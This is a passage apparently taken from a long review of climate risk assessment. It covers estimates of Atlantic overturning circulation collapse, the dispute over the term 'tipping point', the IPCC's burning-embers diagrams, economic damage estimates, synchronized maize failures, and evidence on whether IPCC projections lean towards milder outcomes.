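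Scientists also use "collapse" in two senses. Some mean a circulation that has already become very weak, often below 6 sverdrups (one sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water per second). Others mean the moment when an almost irreversible decline begins. The RAPID instruments, moored across the Atlantic at 26.5° N since 2004, measured an average of 16.9 sverdrups up to 2020.

Measurements do not show whether warming has begun to weaken the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). The AMOC carried 18 to 19 sverdrups in 2004–08 and 15 to 17 in 2011–20, but winds probably caused much of the drop. Keating cites a 2025 paper that estimates the decline at about 1 sverdrup per decade, with a range of 0.4 to 1.6, whereas Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks call the trend insignificant. Researchers estimate that separating human influence from natural swings will require data until at least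 2033.

Indirect evidence goes back further. A patch of the North Atlantic has cooled while most of the world has warmed, and RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, argues that this cooling and a shift in the Gulf Stream are clear evidence that the AMOC has weakened. The IPCC has been less certain, with medium confidence in its 2019 special report on the ocean and ice that the AMOC had weakened since 1850–1900, but only low confidence in AR6 that it had weakened during the twentieth century.

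### Newer studies of the AMOC

Two studies from 2025 support AR6's assessment of the Atlantic overturning circulation. The first tested 34 climate models with various levels of greenhouse gases and fresh water, and found that the circulation is unlikely to collapse to below 6 sverdrups this century. In every case, winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, which sustained some circulation. The second, by Bonan and colleagues, combined a simple physical model with observations and projected a decline of 18 to 43 per cent by 2100.

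Portmann and colleagues (2026) projected that the AMOC would decline by 51 per cent, plus or minus 8, under a medium-emissions scenario. They gave more weight to models that matched measurements of the AMOC and of surface temperature and salinity. David Armstrong McKay explains in *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2026) that the team compared several statistical methods and preferred the one with the smallest error when they left out one model at a time. This is a sensible way to choose a method, but it treats each omitted model as the truth, so it can't detect a flaw that all the models share. In Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* (2026), outside experts said that such results depend heavily on which variables researchers include.

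The 51 per cent is the expected weakening, though some journalists reported it as the chance of a collapse. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf put the chance of an eventual shutdown at more than 50 per cent, but that was an expert judgement based on several studies.

Results for the period after 2100, when most model runs have ended, are more worrying. In a 2025 study led by Sybren Drijfhout, the deep circulation shut down in every model run to 2300 under the highest-emissions scenario, and in at least one model under each of the other scenarios. Extrapolating to the models that had stopped earlier, the researchers estimated that the circulation would eventually shut down in about 70 per cent of models under high emissions, 37 per cent under medium emissions and 25 per cent under low emissions. According to climatetippingpoints.info, these are shares of models, not probabilities for the real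 ocean, and they include gradual declines that involve no tipping point.

Another 2025 study put the threshold at about 2.5 °C of warming and found that a collapse could begin as early as 2063 under medium emissions. René van Westen, who worked on both studies, says a model's AMOC might still carry 12 sverdrups in 2100 while already collapsing. In July 2026, a team led by Philip Holden estimated a 10 to 23 per cent probability that past warming has already committed the AMOC to collapse (Thorsson, 2026, *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests*). Their estimate depends on how much meltwater they assume is coming from Greenland.

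Other recent work is more reassuring. *A Critical Ocean Current for Climate Regulation Is More Resilient Than Expected* (2026), from ESSIC, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports an analysis that found a collapse this century unlikely but not impossible. Drijfhout has also questioned the models behind his own study. He and Sanchez-Franks ask whether some of them are too unstable, because observations show no clear decline and because some models warm too much or react too strongly to cuts in particle pollution. The models may also misrepresent the ocean eddies that move heat and salt around the sinking regions. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks suggest tests for each step in the collapse and stress that they aren't claiming the models are probably wrong. For years, most of the criticism had been that models were too stable, so scientists now disagree about whether they are too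 stable or too unstable.

### What early-warning signals can add

Some researchers look for signs of approaching collapse in measurements instead of relying on projections. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the simple model, a disturbance fades at a rate of 1 − 2s, which is 0.6 when f is 0.16, 0.2 when f is 0.24, and zero at the threshold. Slower recovery makes natural fluctuations larger and longer-lasting, and researchers can look for these changes in ocean records.

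A 2021 study found early-warning signs of an AMOC collapse in eight temperature and salinity series, and a 2023 study predicted a collapse between 2037 and 2109. But the AMOC might collapse in stages, as sinking stops in one region after another. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) uses a model with two such regions and finds that the signals follow the standard theory only very close to each tipping point. That makes it hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse is coming, or when. Niklas Boers, who studies these signals, believes that the AMOC has become less stable but rejects any attempt to predict a date. The signals are therefore some evidence that the danger is growing, but a poor basis for predicting when a collapse would happen.

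### What AR7 could say about the AMOC

AR6's conclusion about this century still looks reasonable. If the AMOC weakened by 59 per cent, the top of Portmann's range, the average flow measured by RAPID would fall from 16.9 to 6.9 sverdrups, which is still above the usual threshold for collapse. But that conclusion doesn't cover the more important question of whether emissions this century could make a later collapse unavoidable. An AMOC collapse could shift the tropical rain belt southwards, weaken the African and Asian monsoons and dry out Europe, whether it was complete in 2090 or 2140.

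Drijfhout et al. (2025) argued that their results no longer fit the "low-likelihood" label and that AR7 should revise AR6's assessment. The results don't contradict AR6, because they concern a later period, but nobody can say with much confidence that the chance of an eventual collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation is low. AR7 could separately assess the chance of a shutdown before 2100 and the chance of becoming committed to a later one, with a confidence level for each. The second assessment would probably have low confidence, but reporting the range of published estimates would still be more useful to governments than leaving the question out.

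### Why models struggle, and what TIPMIP is for

Current climate models generally don't include ice sheets that interact with the ocean, so they leave out meltwater from Greenland, which could weaken the AMOC. Researchers have to add the fresh water manually. In one comparison of eight models, the AMOC recovered in half of them after 0.3 sverdrups of extra fresh water was added, and stayed weak in the other half. That amount is unrealistic, but the experiment shows how much the result depends on the model.

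Models have a similar gap for permafrost. They are beginning to include gradual thaw but mostly lack abrupt thaw, in which the ground collapses. According to a presentation in the WMO proceedings, abrupt thaw would increase carbon emissions by 40 per cent and double the warming effect, compared with gradual thaw alone.

Models of abrupt change are hard to check because satellite measurements of ice sheets date back only to the 1990s and no past climate warmed as fast as today's. Averaging many runs of a model can also hide a collapse that happens in only some of them.

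The Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP) is meant to make the evidence more comparable. Simple models can show the conditions under which a system tips, and more complex ones can then test whether it still tips with more feedbacks and links to other systems. The project also plans to distinguish tipping from gradual change and to combine estimates of likelihood and impact. Its results could help AR7's authors judge whether a finding such as AMOC collapse depends on the type of model, but they can't correct for a process that all the models lack. They may also come too late for AR7, since the Paris workshop advised authors to assess some of the project's simulations only "if available".

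### The dispute over the term

In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that scientists should use more specific language than "tipping point". They point out that people now apply the term to ice sheets, migration, electric cars and food waste, which have little in common. Even within climate science, it covers ice-sheet loss, which is irreversible but not abrupt, and sometimes Arctic summer sea ice, whose decline appears to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying.

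They also object to the word "point", which implies a single threshold. In at least one climate model, the AMOC collapses in some runs and not in others under identical emissions. The simple model shows how natural variations can tip the system before f reaches its threshold of 0.25. With f at 0.24, the current is stable, but a chance disturbance that pushes the flow below 0.4 makes it collapse. So it would make more sense to give a probability of tipping at each level of warming than a single critical temperature.

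Their other objections are political. Threats that seem distant and uncertain rarely prompt governments to act, whereas floods and heatwaves sometimes do. Many negotiators interviewed or surveyed in 2017 confused the 1.5 °C target with a physical tipping point. If the world passes 1.5 °C without an obvious catastrophe, scientists could lose credibility, and people who believe it is already too late may give up. Kopp and colleagues present several of these claims as hypotheses that need testing. An experiment they cite found no significant difference in sense of control between people who read about tipping points and people who read about steady change. This result undermines the claim that the term motivates people, but it also gives little support to the claim that the term does harm.

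*Tipping into Confusion*, a short commentary, accepts that the term "tipping point" can confuse but argues that scientists need some shorthand for systems whose feedbacks change. It compares the term with "ecosystem services", another imperfect label for a complicated set of relationships. At the Paris workshop, a moderator suggested that talk of tipping points distracts people and can cause fatalism, and most participants held up yellow cards, meaning "some agreement".

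Kopp and colleagues want researchers to state whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying, and to describe poorly understood dangers as "unknown-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes. The WCRP's review of tipping points partly follows this advice by listing typical traits, including a long delay before the full effects appear. But it counts a large-scale system as a tipping system if it has one or more of these traits. Because deep uncertainty is one of them, the definition could include almost any large-scale system that scientists understand poorly.

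The workshop's proposed definition is stricter than AR6's. It focuses on the part of the Earth system that tips rather than on the tipping point. That part must undergo self-reinforcing changes once it crosses a critical threshold, and the changes must be abrupt, irreversible on human timescales, or both. AR6's definition didn't require a change to reinforce itself, so the new one would probably exclude ocean heat content, ocean acidification and Arctic summer sea ice from AR6's list. The participants did not agree on whether to say "element" or "system", and they left "human timescales" for AR7's authors to define. How that term is defined matters for the AMOC, which AR6 expects to recover "within centuries" if the forcing reverses.

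## Effects on people: risk diagrams, damage estimates and cascades

If the AMOC collapsed and the African monsoon weakened, the harm would depend on how many people in the region live on rain-fed crops and whether they could afford food from elsewhere. WGII, which assesses such harm, defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences for people or ecosystems. This definition doesn't require a probability, so WGII can assess a risk even when nobody knows how likely it is.

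### The four parts of a risk

Climate researchers divide a risk into four parts:

- Hazard: the physical event or trend, such as a heatwave or a rising sea.
- Exposure: the people, property and ecosystems in its path.
- Vulnerability: how easily the hazard harms them.
- Response: what people do about it. Responses usually reduce risk but can add to it, for example when farmers grow fuel crops on land that used to produce food.

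Kemp and colleagues map the risk from extreme heat by combining hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They define extreme heat as an average annual temperature above 29 °C, which today occurs on only 0.8 per cent of the world's land, where about 30 million people live. With fairly high emissions (SSP3-7.0) and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people would live in such heat by around 2070, many of them in countries that already score badly on an index of state fragility. The map shows where extreme heat and state fragility could overlap, but it doesn't estimate deaths, and it uses today's fragility scores for conditions about fifty years from now.

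O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, sorted more than 120 risks from the rest of WGII's volume into eight groups, such as food security and human health. They found that risks in most groups could become severe worldwide if high warming coincided with high vulnerability, weak adaptation or both. Many local risks could become severe even without high warming. A moderately warm world of poor and badly governed countries could therefore suffer more than a hotter world that had prepared, so temperature projections alone can't show which would suffer more.

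### How experts draw burning embers

The IPCC summarises these findings in burning embers, vertical bars that change colour as warming increases. There is one bar for each of the five Reasons for Concern, and four colours:

| Colour | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | Scientists can't detect any impacts and attribute them to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | They can, with at least medium confidence |
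| Red | High | Impacts are severe and widespread |
| Purple | Very high | Severe impacts are very likely to be irreversible or long-lasting, and people or ecosystems have little ability to adapt |

For AR6, a group of authors placed the colour changes in several steps:

1. They read the literature on observed impacts and on projected impacts at different levels of warming.
2. Each of them estimated, alone and anonymously, the warming at which the risk moves from one level to the next.
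3. A facilitator sent everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts could revise their own.
4. They discussed their reasons online and agreed on a range and a median for each change.
5. Chapter authors who had not taken part reviewed the results, and left all of them as they were.

The anonymous round guards against the groupthink that the IPCC's 2010 uncertainty guidance warned about, but the experts have no formula for turning evidence into a temperature. For extreme weather, they placed the transition to very high risk between 1.8 and 2.5 °C, with a median of 2 °C. They cited a growing risk of crop failure in several major farming regions at once, and soil droughts around the Mediterranean that would last two to three times as long at 2 °C as in the late twentieth century. But for wildfires and marine heatwaves, they found clear evidence of very high risk only at 3 °C. Experts who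 gave more weight to fire than to food might have placed the transition at a higher temperature.

### The diagram missing from AR4

Scientists updated the 2001 embers diagram for the Fourth Assessment Report in 2007, but the IPCC left it out. The environmental news site Grist quoted the reporter Andy Revkin, whose sources mainly blamed officials from the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The IPCC approves summaries by consensus, so a few determined governments can keep a figure out. The report kept the diagram's five categories in its text and called them a viable framework.

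Governments criticised the diagram, and some scientists also thought its colour bars were too vague or subjective, according to *Climate ‘Embers’ Burning Brighter* (2009). The scientists' objection was fair in 2007, before the IPCC had a formal procedure for placing the colours, and it probably made the diagram easier to block.

Smith, Schneider and colleagues (2009) then published the update themselves in *Assessing dangerous climate change through an update of the IPCC “reasons for concern”*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They judged that serious risks would begin at smaller temperature rises than the 2001 version had shown. Co-author Michael Mastrandrea later led the writing of the IPCC's 2010 guidance on uncertainty. The embers diagram returned in AR5, so governments had only delayed it by one report.

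### How the risks moved between AR5 and AR6

The table shows the warming above pre-industrial levels at which the experts judged that risk becomes high and then very high, with AR6's confidence in brackets.

| Reason for Concern | High risk, AR5 | High risk, AR6 | Very high risk, AR6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs and small islands | about 1.6 °C | 0.7–1.2 °C | 1.2–2.0 °C (high) |
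| Extreme weather events | about 1.6 °C | 1.0–1.5 °C | 1.8–2.5 °C (medium) |
| Distribution of impacts, meaning harm to the most vulnerable | 1.6–2.6 °C | 1.5–2.0 °C | 2.0–3.5 °C (medium) |
| Global aggregate impacts, such as total economic damage or species loss | about 3.6 °C | 1.5–2.5 °C | 2.5–4.5 °C (medium) |
| Large-scale singular events, such as ice-sheet collapse | 1.6–3.6 °C | 1.5–2.5 °C | 2.5–4.0 °C (low) |

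Every category reached dangerous levels of risk at a lower temperature than before, with the largest drop in global aggregate impacts. New research on biodiversity at 1.5 and 2 °C explains some of this shift, but part of it may be because different people made the judgements each time.

AR6's diagrams also show purple, the color for very high risk, in some places where AR5 had not assessed it. For most categories, AR5 had too little literature to place the transition to very high risk. O'Neill and colleagues state in their summary that two categories reached very high risk in AR5, but in their section on the distribution of impacts they write that the transition had not been assessed before for that category. That seems to leave unique and threatened systems as the only category that reached very high risk in AR5, at about 2.6 °C.

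Kemp and colleagues write that AR6 lists all five concerns as very high for temperatures of 1.2 to 4.5 °C. Those figures are the lowest start and the highest end of the five transitions to very high risk. At 2 °C, two of the five concerns are still moving from moderate to high.

The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C put very high risk from large-scale singular events above 5 °C, and AR6 lowered that threshold to between 2.5 and 4 °C. For ice sheets, O'Neill and colleagues mostly assessed the sea-level rise to which warming would commit the world over 2,000 years, which is 2 to 6 metres for a peak of 2 °C. A reader who sees purple, the colour for very high risk, at 3 °C could easily mistake it for a forecast of ice-sheet collapse this century.

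### What the colours leave out

The experts consider an impact's likelihood, size and timing, and people's ability to respond, then combine all four into a single colour. A near-certain loss of coral reefs and an ice-sheet collapse of unknown probability can therefore both be purple. The dots beside each bar show confidence in where the colour changes, not the probability of the harm.

Purple is also the highest level on the scale. The bars extend to 5 °C of warming, and all five are fully purple from 4.5 °C, so the diagram can't show the difference between a very bad outcome and a catastrophe. The category of global aggregate impacts includes lives affected, but it combines them with money, species and ecosystems, and the lower end of the temperature range over which it turns purple reflects biodiversity loss. No colour corresponds to a number of deaths, so the scale can't show Kemp and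 colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe, the loss of a quarter of humanity.

Each bar also treats its category separately. AR5 used the term "emergent risk" for a risk that arises when parts of a complex system interact, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't explicitly include such risks because there was too little research. They also left out risks from people's responses, to keep the effect of warming clear. Elsewhere in the chapter they conclude, with limited evidence but high agreement, that severe risks could amplify one another this century.

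According to the WMO proceedings, scientists at the 2025 Paris workshop recommended drawing embers with and without tipping events, and drawing separate embers for individual tipping systems. This would show how much worse 3 °C of warming would be if the AMOC also collapsed. Readers would still need a separate statement of how likely the collapse is.

### Research and damage estimates above 3 °C

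Researchers have studied the effects of 1.5 or 2 °C of warming more than those of 3 °C or above, partly because 1.5 and 2 °C are the Paris Agreement's targets. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, mostly from 1985 to 2013, found that only 189, or 9 per cent, had a dedicated discussion of extreme health impacts or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. Kemp and colleagues also cite AR5, which said there were few estimates of global economic losses at 3 °C and above. AR6 had more estimates, but they varied more.

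Economists produce these estimates in three main ways. Statistical studies measure how economies responded to past temperatures and extend the relationship to a hotter world. Structural models simulate industries, trade and some adaptation. Meta-analyses fit a curve through existing estimates. The statistical studies usually give the highest losses, and the gaps between estimates widen as warming increases. AR6 charted estimates from a 2017 meta-analysis and a 2015 statistical study. The meta-analysis, by William Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat, put the loss at about 2 per cent of world income at 3 °C and 8 per cent at 6 °C. The statistical study, led by Marshall Burke, found a loss of about 23 per cent by 2100 under very high emissions.

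Much of the disagreement over damage estimates is about whether warming lowers output once or slows growth every year. If a hotter climate makes an economy 2 per cent smaller and it then grows as before, it will still be 2 per cent smaller after 75 years than it would have been. If the climate instead cuts annual growth by half a percentage point, the gap will be about 31 per cent after 75 years, because the losses accumulate. Past data don't settle which is closer to the truth at temperatures that no modern economy has experienced.

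A more recent estimate shows how sensitive the statistical studies can be to flawed data. In 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz calculated in *Nature* that the world was already committed to an income loss of 19 per cent within 26 years. Other economists found that unreliable data from one country, Uzbekistan, had strongly influenced the results, and the three retracted the paper in December 2025.

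AR6's authors concluded that they could not identify a robust range of damage. They said only that losses could be higher than AR5 had estimated, and they had low confidence even in that. They were more definite about the worst case, finding with medium confidence that at about 4.4 °C, with minimal adaptation, yearly losses could match or exceed those of the worst recessions in history, and persist. Such figures are a poor guide to human catastrophe, because the poorest people contribute little to world output. A famine that killed millions of them might barely register in it. (Whether a small chance of enormous damage should dominate the calculation is a separate dispute among economists.)

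### Maize losses in several countries at once

Kemp and colleagues write that the top four maize-producing regions account for 87 per cent of production, and that the yearly chance of losses above 10 per cent in those regions rises from 7 per cent at 2 °C of warming to 86 per cent at 4 °C. In their source, *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues, 2018), these figures describe the four largest exporters, which account for 87 per cent of world exports. The four largest producers, with China in place of Ukraine, grow 68 per cent of the world's maize, and their chances of such losses are 6 per cent at 2 °C and 87 per cent at 4 °C. The error hardly changes the probabilities, but it overstates the share of the world's maize at risk.

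Tigchelaar and colleagues compared maize yields from 1980 to 2008 with temperature and rainfall in seven types of growing region. Warmth helps maize up to a point, but in most regions heat above 29 °C cuts yields sharply. They then raised the temperatures in the 1979–2008 weather record and calculated how often yields in each country's most productive area would fall more than 10 per cent below the 1999–2008 average.

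| Exporter | Yearly chance of a loss above 10%, at 2 °C | At 4 °C |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68.6% | 100.0% |
| Brazil | 38.7% | 90.5% |
| Argentina | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| Ukraine | 51.8% | 98.2% |
| All four in the same year | 6.9% | 86.1% |

The last row is the product of the four above it, which assumes that the weather in each country is independent of the weather in the others. This is doubtful, because climate patterns such as El Niño can affect several regions at once. The assumption matters a great deal at 2 °C, where the joint chance could be anywhere up to Brazil's 38.7 per cent, depending on how the weather is linked. It hardly matters at 4 °C, because the countries' chances of avoiding a loss add up to only 14.4 per cent, so the joint chance must be between 85.6 per cent and Brazil's 90.5 per cent.

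The 4 °C result, though, describes a permanently smaller harvest more than a shock. Average production would fall by 46 per cent in the United States, 29 per cent in Argentina and 19 per cent in Brazil, so even an ordinary year would miss the threshold. The 7 per cent result at 2 °C, a bad year about once in 14, is closer to what people mean by simultaneous crop failure.

Tigchelaar and colleagues added 2 °C and 4 °C of warming to a climate that was already more than half a degree warmer than the IPCC's 1850–1900 baseline. Their 2 °C is therefore about 2.6 °C in the IPCC's terms, slightly below the median warming projected for 2100 under AR7's Medium scenario. Their 4 °C is about 4.6 °C, above the 95th percentile for 2100 under the High scenario.

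The calculation assumes no new heat-tolerant varieties and constant farming technology, which probably makes the losses too large, although breeders have made only modest progress on heat tolerance. It also leaves out changes in rainfall and any increase in temperature variability, both of which could make the losses larger. Extra carbon dioxide helps maize less than it helps wheat or rice. At 4 °C of warming, summers in many places would be hotter than any in the data, so no statistical model has been fitted to such conditions.

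Other studies get very different numbers because they measure different things. One that O'Neill and colleagues cite found that the risk of simultaneous maize failure rises from 6 per cent in the historical climate to 40 per cent at 1.5 °C of warming. *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) used soil moisture from climate models to estimate the chance that drought will hit a record-shattering share of the world's maize land at least once between 2026 and 2099. The chance is 52 per cent under intermediate emissions (32 to 80 per cent across models) and 60 per cent under high emissions. The 52 per cent figure is equivalent to an average of about 1 per cent a year. All of these studies find that the risk rises with warming, but a government deciding how much grain to store would need to know which kind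 of failure each one measures.

### From a lost harvest to hunger

Tigchelaar and colleagues calculate that at 4 °C of warming the four exporters would together produce 139 million tonnes less maize a year. The world exported about 125 million tonnes a year in 2012–2017, of which these four countries supplied about 109 million. They could keep exporting that much only by using far less at home, where maize is also used for animal feed and fuel. At 2 °C they would produce 53 million tonnes less, equal to 43 per cent of world exports.

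Storage and trade normally make up for local crop losses, as *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* explains, but low stocks and export restrictions weaken this protection. Reserves work for a rare bad year but are little help if nearly every year is bad, because there is no surplus to refill them.

Tigchelaar and colleagues did not calculate prices, so the evidence here comes from the food crisis of 2006–2008, when the world price of maize rose by 83 per cent. Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine, three of the four exporters in the table, banned maize exports to protect their own consumers, while importing countries made imports cheaper. These policies caused about one-ninth of the price rise, or roughly 9 percentage points. They are an example of the response part of risk, because each government's attempt to protect its people raised prices for everyone else.

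Domestic prices move on average about two-thirds as much as world prices, according to data from 82 countries. If that held for a larger shock, a doubling of the world price would raise the price in a typical country by a little over 60 per cent. This average does not show the effect on the poorest households, which spend much of their income on staple foods, or on countries that import most of their grain.

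Estimates of the effects beyond food prices can't be linked into a single chain. Models project that climate change will put 8 to 80 million more people at risk of hunger in 2050, but they cover warming of 1.5 to 2.9 °C and don't start from a simultaneous loss in the main exporting countries. AR6 finds that climate variability and extremes are associated with more conflict, but that the link is weak compared with other social and economic causes. It found insufficient evidence to attribute any armed conflict to climate change. Food prices did contribute to unrest in 2008, and governments without a safety net for consumers are vulnerable when prices jump. But nobody has a defensible estimate of how many people would die, or how many states would fail, after a given loss of maize. Kemp and colleagues are right that this part of the chain needs research, and the 86 per cent figure is no substitute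 for it.

### Shocks that societies absorb and shocks that spread

The Paris workshop's participants distinguished two ways a physical change can affect societies. In what they called propagation, the effects travel through trade, prices or migration, but societies absorb them. In a cascade, a physical tipping event sets off a self-sustaining social and ecological collapse. The same hazard can lead to either, depending on how vulnerable the affected societies are, and especially on their governance, economic stability and peace.

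The crisis of 2006–2008 looks more like propagation. It hurt a great many people, but grain trade continued. It would have become a cascade if, for example, hunger had brought down governments, the resulting disorder had cut the next harvest, and more exporters had then banned grain exports. The workshop's report suggests mapping the links as causal networks, but it doesn't say how to tell in advance when propagation will turn into a self-sustaining collapse.

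The participants' terminology may also cause confusion. AR6 used "cascading impacts" for a sequence of effects from an extreme event that ends up much larger than the initial impact. The workshop's proposed definition covers any event or trend whose impacts trigger further impacts, whatever their size. The 2006–2008 crisis would count as a cascade under that definition, but as propagation under the distinction the same report recommends. AR7 will need a separate term for self-sustaining cascades if readers are to recognise them.

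The work may also be missed because it is divided among chapters. The workshop suggested classifying high-impact events by the scale of the event and of its consequences. Droughts that strike several major farming regions and cause a global food shortage count as regional events with global impacts, and the participants assigned them to WGI's third and seventh chapters. The new chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points would cover the AMOC and the Amazon.

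## Whether IPCC reports lean towards milder outcomes

IPCC reports can accidentally overlook a risk that falls between chapters, such as crop failure in several regions at once. Some researchers suspect that the reports also lean systematically towards milder outcomes. This could mean that authors pay too much attention to low levels of warming, or that their projections turn out lower than what later happens. Either could be true without the other. Researchers have tested the first by counting words and the second by comparing old projections with later measurements.

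### Counting temperatures

In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider and colleagues counted every temperature written in the form "3 °C" in AR5's Working Group volumes and the special reports published up to 2020. (Luke Kemp, who later led *Climate Endgame*, was a co-author.) They compared each temperature's share of the mentions with the probability of that much warming at different carbon dioxide concentrations, as estimated in 2015 by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. They focused on 700 ppm, which many of AR6's scenarios pass by 2100, and 550 ppm, which they expected if governments carried out their announced policies.

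At 700 ppm, 3 °C is the most probable warming, but it accounts for less than 3 per cent of the mentions. Warming of 3 °C or more has a probability of about two-thirds but accounts for just over 10 per cent of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more has a probability of 10 per cent but accounts for less than 1 per cent. Over half of all the mentions are of 1.5 °C, partly because governments had commissioned a special report on it.

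Wagner and Weitzman's probabilities are for eventual warming, which takes centuries, whereas most IPCC projections stop at 2100. At 700 ppm, an eventual warming of 6 °C would require a climate sensitivity of about 4.5 °C, and there is roughly a 10 per cent chance that the sensitivity is higher than that. Warming of 6 °C by 2100 is far less likely, since even under AR7's High scenario the 95th percentile for that year is 4.4 °C. The 10 per cent chance is therefore no reason for authors writing about this century to mention 6 °C one time in ten.

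The mismatch also depends on the concentration chosen. Jehn and colleagues report that the mentions match the probabilities at 550 ppm, which they had described as the result of announced policies, if they leave out the special report on 1.5 °C. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from that one commissioned report and from the assumption that governments will fall well short of their plans.

Another flaw works in the opposite direction, because the count included any temperature, whatever it described. AR5's WGII volume mentions 8 °C three times, but one mention refers to local warming in the Arctic and another to the best temperature for salmon. When the team checked mentions of 5 to 10 °C by hand, the share that referred to a change in global temperature ranged from none (for 10 °C) to 57 per cent (for 7 °C). Most of the global mentions described warming since the last ice age or possible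 values of climate sensitivity. IPCC authors therefore wrote even less about a future world at 5 °C or above than the counts suggest.

A follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues (2022), *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, covered about 11,000 temperature mentions in nearly every IPCC report published up to April 2022. In the first four assessment reports, temperatures above and below 2 °C got roughly equal attention. The balance moved towards 2 °C in AR5 and towards 1.5 and 2 °C in AR6, where only 14 per cent of mentions are above 2 °C and 49 per cent are of 1.5 °C. Excluding the special report on 1.5 °C lowers the 1.5 °C share only to 45 per cent.

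The team looked for other explanations for the move towards low temperatures. AR6 narrowed the range of climate sensitivity at both ends, so this can't explain it. A change in focus from 2100 to the middle of the century should also have shifted the years mentioned, but their spread is fairly similar in AR4, AR5 and AR6.

These percentages can fall, though, even when the number of high mentions rises. If one report mentions warming 100 times, with half of the mentions above 2 °C, and a longer one mentions it 500 times, with 14 per cent above 2 °C, the number of high mentions rises from 50 to 70. The count also doesn't distinguish sentences about life in a 1.5 °C world from sentences about how to meet the 1.5 °C target. WGIII chapters that compare ways of meeting the target may include the number hundreds of times without discussing how bad climate change could get. When Jehn posted the paper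 on an online forum, a reader suggested counting how many of the low temperatures appear near phrases such as "Paris Agreement", which would help to separate the two uses. Jehn promised to look into it.

### How earlier projections turned out

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that IPCC projections have been too mild. They propose that scientists err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an unsurprising one. Their evidence comes from studies that compared the projections with what happened later.

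The table uses two of their cases, from the 2001 and 2007 reports. The 1990 case comes from Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, the 1995 case from Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, and the 2013 case from Climate Lab Book's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* (2023).

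| IPCC report | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | Global warming | Slower than projected, because the forcing from greenhouse gases rose less quickly than the authors had assumed |
| Second, 1995 | Almost 8 cm of sea-level rise in 30 years | 9 cm |
| Third, 2001 | Sea level rising by less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year in 1993–2006 |
| Fourth, 2007 | Decline of Arctic summer sea ice | Faster than in any of the models |
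| Fifth, 2013 | 2016–2035 likely to be 0.3–0.7 °C warmer than 1986–2005 | 2016–2022 was in the middle to upper half of the range |

Past projections of global temperature have not consistently erred towards too much or too little warming. Hausfather and colleagues tested 17 projections that scientists, including IPCC authors, had published since 1970. Ten matched the warming that followed, four were too warm and three too cool. Many modellers had misjudged future emissions, which is a separate problem from errors in climate physics. After the team corrected for this, 14 of the 17 matched. The IPCC's 1990 projection was too warm because it assumed that forcing would rise 55 per cent faster than it did.

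The climate models used in AR6 have on average warmed about 25 per cent faster than the world since 1970, according to an analysis by Zeke Hausfather republished as Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025). AR6 corrected for this, which brought its projections closer to those of the older models. But the world has warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the past 15 years, and the trend over the past 18 years is above the 95th percentile of the models used in AR5. Hausfather thinks that natural variability explains part of this, and that it's too early to know whether the faster-warming models were right. If they were, AR6's corrected projections will look too low, though there were good reasons for the correction.

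Sea level is different, because IPCC reports have repeatedly underestimated the ice sheets' contribution. The 1995 projection was only about 1 centimetre too low in total, but it underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about a centimetre. Such errors may not offset each other over a century, because only the ice sheets could add metres. AR4 left future changes in rapid ice flow out of its range. However, the WCRP reports that tide-gauge trends since 1970, extended to 2050, support AR6's mid-range projections.

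Some of the other evidence for "least drama" is weaker. Brysse and colleagues counted the IPCC's emissions scenarios as an underestimate because carbon dioxide emissions in the 2000s were following the highest of them, but the designers of AR7's scenarios now call that path implausible. On hurricanes, AR4 went slightly further than other experts. It judged that people had more likely than not contributed to the increase in intense storms, whereas ten specialists concluded in 2010 that the changes might still be natural. The IPCC's 2012 special report then assigned low confidence to the human contribution. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are a small part of all climate projections, and that each may have several causes.

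These comparisons all cover central projections over a few decades. An outcome with a 5 per cent probability should fail to occur 19 times out of 20, so even a perfect record on average warming would be little evidence that the IPCC has described the worst outcomes well.

### Where the caution could come from

In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter turned out warmer than expected, and no hole formed. *The Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said that the agency would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues think that such experiences teach scientists caution. Between 2008 and 2011, they interviewed ozone researchers and Antarctic specialists, including the chemist Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports. Harris thought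 that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He linked this to the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, the lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity. Harris's experience gives his view some weight, but it doesn't show that any particular number would have been higher without the attacks.

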